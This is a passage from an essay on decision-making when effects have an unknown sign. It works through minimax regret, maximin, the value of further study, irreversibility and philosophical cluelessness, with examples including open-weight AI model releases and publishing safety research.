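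Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends such guesses with evidence from forecasting. In December 2017 Lewis put the chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro by the end of 2018 at 10 per cent, despite knowing little about most of them. None did. One success proves little, but the median forecaster on the questions Lewis answered had an average error score of about 0.32, where lower is better and always answering 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. People's guesses can beat chance even when their evidence is thin. But forecasters of elections and referendums usually have past cases to compare and learn the result within a year or two, whereas nobody has a record of guesses about the long-run effects of AI safety research.

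### Minimax regret

The regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result one could have had with full knowledge. A minimax-regret rule, an idea that goes back to Leonard Savage in 1951, picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. The government can also give the scheme to a randomly chosen share of the unemployed:

| Share who get the scheme | Regret if it helps | Regret if it harms | Largest regret |
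| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The best share is the possible gain divided by the sum of the possible gain and loss, or 3/5 here. For the earlier training scheme, whose effect could be anywhere from −45 to +55 percentage points, it is 55 per cent.

This rule uses no probabilities, so it gives 60 per cent even if the scheme is almost certain to help. It also depends heavily on the extremes, which people disagree about most in the AI debates. If the possible loss were 12 instead of 2, the share would fall to 20 per cent. The rule also does not always give a single answer once data come in. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that when the data leave the effect uncertain enough, infinitely many ways of using them minimise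 the largest regret.

Splitting the population also lets the government watch what happens and adjust the share. In an example Manski invented, pupils in a school district complete 2.7 of the four years of high school on average. Nobody knows what the average would be under a new summer programme, so it could be anything from 0 to 4. The district therefore gives the programme to (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5 per cent, of pupils. After a year, 90 per cent of them have completed their first year, so their final average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9, and the district raises the share to 40 per cent. It then raises the share to 50 and 70 per cent, and gives the programme to everyone once the average turns out to be 3.1.

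Some people will object that the government is treating identical people differently. Manski replies that random tax audits and jury service also treat identical people differently, but grants that a society may insist on equal treatment. Manski also imagines a fatal disease with two possible cures, only one of which works. If doctors give everyone the same cure, everybody lives or everybody dies. If they give each cure to half the population, half will live. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

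### Avoiding the worst outcome

A cautious government might choose the option with the best worst case, a rule economists call maximin. The worst result of adopting the scheme is 2 fewer jobs and the worst result of rejecting it is no change, so the government rejects it. It would reject it even if the scheme had a 99 per cent chance of helping.

More evidence may not change this. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that, in a large class of problems, a decision-maker who follows maximin can do no better than to ignore all the data. Any study can mislead by chance, so a government that adopts the scheme after good results risks adopting a harmful one, and it can be sure of doing no harm only if it never adopts the scheme.

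The rule is less clear when inaction could also be disastrous. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Paralyzing principle*, published by the Cato Institute, gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water, which in the worst case might kill over 100 people a year. But a stricter limit could also kill people if it made tap water so expensive that some households switched to untested wells. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) concludes that a strong rule against creating risks "leads in no direction at all", because every option creates some.

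In the later *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, but finds it attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. An article in the law and security publication Lawfare describes a widely held view that precaution can justify regulating a new technology with a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and considers AI in light of that view.

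That argument is strongest when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's. If an open-weight model helped someone start a pandemic, the damage would probably be far greater than the harm from withholding the model, so caution favours keeping it private. Caution is a poorer guide for hacking, because publishing a model could help criminals rob a bank, while withholding it could leave the bank's defenders with closed models that refuse to help.

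### What is another study worth?

If the government thinks the training scheme has an even chance of helping, adopting it is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 jobs per 100 people on average. With a perfect study, the government would adopt the scheme only if it helped, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The study is therefore worth up to 1 job per 100 people, or 1,000 jobs if 100,000 people are eligible. If the scheme has a 95 per cent chance of helping, the study is worth only a tenth as much, because it would probably not change the government's decision.

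Suppose a study gives the right sign 80 per cent of the time. A bad result lowers the chance that the scheme helps from 50 to 20 per cent, below the 40 per cent threshold, so the government rejects the scheme. The study can change the decision and is worth 0.5 jobs per 100 people. If the study gives the right sign only 55 per cent of the time, a bad result lowers the chance to 45 per cent, and the government should adopt the scheme anyway. The study is then worth nothing because neither result would change the decision.

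A small net effect makes studies more like the second one. In the pay example, the employer's trial with 393 people per group would give the right sign 99.7 per cent of the time for the 10-minute substitution effect, but only 61 per cent for the 1-minute net effect. Choosing wrongly also does less harm when the effect is small. A study large enough to find the sign may therefore cost more than the answer is worth, unless the policy covers a whole country or the outcome is death.

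### Steps that nobody can reverse

Delay is worth more when a decision is permanent. Imagine that the training scheme would run for ten years, with a new group of 100 people each year, and that its sign will become clear after the first year. With an even chance that it helps, the average gains over ten years are:

| Choice | If the government can cancel the scheme | If it can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
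| Adopt now | 14 jobs | 5 jobs |
| Wait a year, then decide | 13.5 jobs | 13.5 jobs |

If the government can cancel the scheme, waiting loses the 0.5 jobs expected from the first year. If it can't, waiting gains 8.5 jobs by avoiding the risk of nine more years of harm. A developer can still publish a model's weights next month but can't take them back once they are published, which is an argument for waiting.

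The argument for waiting assumes that waiting brings an answer. If the government can learn only by running the scheme, it will know no more after a year of waiting than it did before. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for instance to patients who die before a good drug becomes available. A small trial often solves both problems, since it produces evidence without committing everyone.

Some choices can't be tested by treating only part of a population. In Manski's example of carbon emissions, a government could tax some firms and not others, but all of them share one atmosphere, so nobody can compare a warmer climate with a cooler one. Likewise, a developer can't publish an AI model's weights to only part of the world, because the first person to download them can pass them on. Countries and states can try different policies, which Manski sees as a useful kind of experiment. But such comparisons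 have limits, as in the death-penalty research, where states chose their own laws and their murder rates could differ for many other reasons.

### Weakening one of the mechanisms

One can change a policy to weaken its harmful mechanism instead of simply accepting or rejecting the policy. Existing research can guide the change because it often shows clearly how each mechanism works, even when it can't show which is stronger.

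Tax is the simplest case. If the government returns the revenue from a tax rise in equal payments, the income effect largely disappears, so the sign is clear and hours should fall. But the government may not want hours to fall, and it can't spend the revenue on anything else. To increase hours, it could lower the tax on each hour and recover the money with a fixed charge. For the worker in the pay example, a 10 per cent rise in take-home pay would add about two hours to her week with the fixed charge, compared with 16 minutes without it. However, the charge would take the same amount from low earners as from high earners.

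A government can combine safety devices with stricter enforcement. The device in the earlier example would cut deaths from 100 to 84 if nobody drove differently, but only to 92 if crashes rose by 10 per cent. If speed cameras kept the rise to 2 per cent, deaths would be about 86. The government has to pay for the cameras, and drivers lose the time they would have saved by going faster.

An AI developer could give a new model to trusted security teams for three months before publishing the weights. If organisations fix a tenth of their remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed 27 per cent before attackers get the model. Other defenders go without the model during that time, and the developer has to decide whom to trust. A rival may also publish a similar model first. Publishing the weights is still permanent, but the developer can cancel the release if the early users find something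 alarming.

Safety researchers can publish some of their work and withhold the rest. In the break-even example, a project removed 1 point of risk but added 1.5 by speeding up AI by half a month, with each month of speed-up adding 3 points. If the researchers withheld the details that make models more powerful, they might cut the speed-up to a tenth of a month and the risk removed to 0.8 points. The project would then lower risk by 0.5 points instead of raising it by 0.5. But other researchers couldn't check or build on what was withheld, and rivals can learn a lot just from hearing that something works. The researchers also have to judge in advance which details are dangerous.

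The revised policy is also a new policy, and it may have side effects that nobody has studied.

### Cluelessness

These methods deal only with consequences that somebody has thought of. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks what to do about the rest. Helping an old woman across the road slightly changes when other people meet and which children they conceive, and one of those children could become a dictator. But so could a child conceived because you didn't help her, and we have no reason to think either more likely. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and argues that it should not affect the decision, because the two possibilities cancel out in expected value.

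Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect good long-run effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving out bed nets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world is overpopulated and that it is underpopulated. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. Opposing mechanisms with an unknown net sign have the same structure. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) replies that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks.

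Greaves accepts that it may be right to settle on probabilities and calculate the expected value. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) calls this naive, because the evidence often doesn't justify any single number. On Mogensen's view, a reasonable person could hold a set of probabilities and call one option better only if all of them favour it. If the chance that the training scheme helps could be anything from 30 to 60 per cent, its expected value lies between −0.5 and +1 jobs, so the government may adopt or reject it.

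Lewis objects that a single extreme probability can then block a choice that looks better under all the others. Evidence may not help. Someone who starts by allowing every possible bias for a coin, and every degree of resistance to evidence about it, will still allow almost any bias after a thousand flips. Lewis prefers to make best guesses and work on those that more thought could improve. The effect of population on technology is harder to study than the effect of nets on malaria, but Lewis thinks it deserves more study because it matters more to the total.

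In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) replies to critics that success at forecasting near-term events is only weak evidence that people can guess an action's total consequences. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for everyone, now and in the future, gives no reason to prefer any action to any other, though honesty and compassion can still guide people.

Others would decide using only the effects they understand. In an example from *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), saving a child from malaria is worth 10 and granting a sick child's wish is worth 1. But saving lives might use up resources that future people need, so the malaria donation's total expected value could be anywhere from −60 to +15, against 6 for the wish. Setting the distant future aside leaves 10 against 1, which favors the malaria donation. This approach is dangerous when mechanisms oppose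 each other. For example, the effect of seat-belt laws on pedestrians is unclear, so someone who set it aside would ignore the people most likely to be harmed.

In August 2026 a competition invited replies to DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 essays. *Results cluelessness critiques competition* reports that the judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, had not significantly changed their minds. All three had published work on the subject, so their unchanged views are weak evidence that the argument is sound. One of the winning essays, Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, argues that one option can be better than another to a degree. Its formula divides the midpoint of the scheme's range of expected values, 0.25, by half the width of the range, 0.75, which gives a third. On this scale, 0 means no preference, and 1 or more means that no probability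 in the set favours rejecting the scheme. DiGiovanni's main worry is that the edges of the range are too vague for such a calculation.

Greaves points out that people face the same problem when they choose a degree or a job, as do governments when they consider a war or a tax rise. Most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. Perhaps those who worry about bed nets should worry less, or perhaps something else explains their unease. Decisions about seat belts and pay are closer to these everyday cases, because most of the effects appear within a few years and studies have narrowed the plausible range. Safety research is closer to bed nets, because its main benefits and harms lie in the future.
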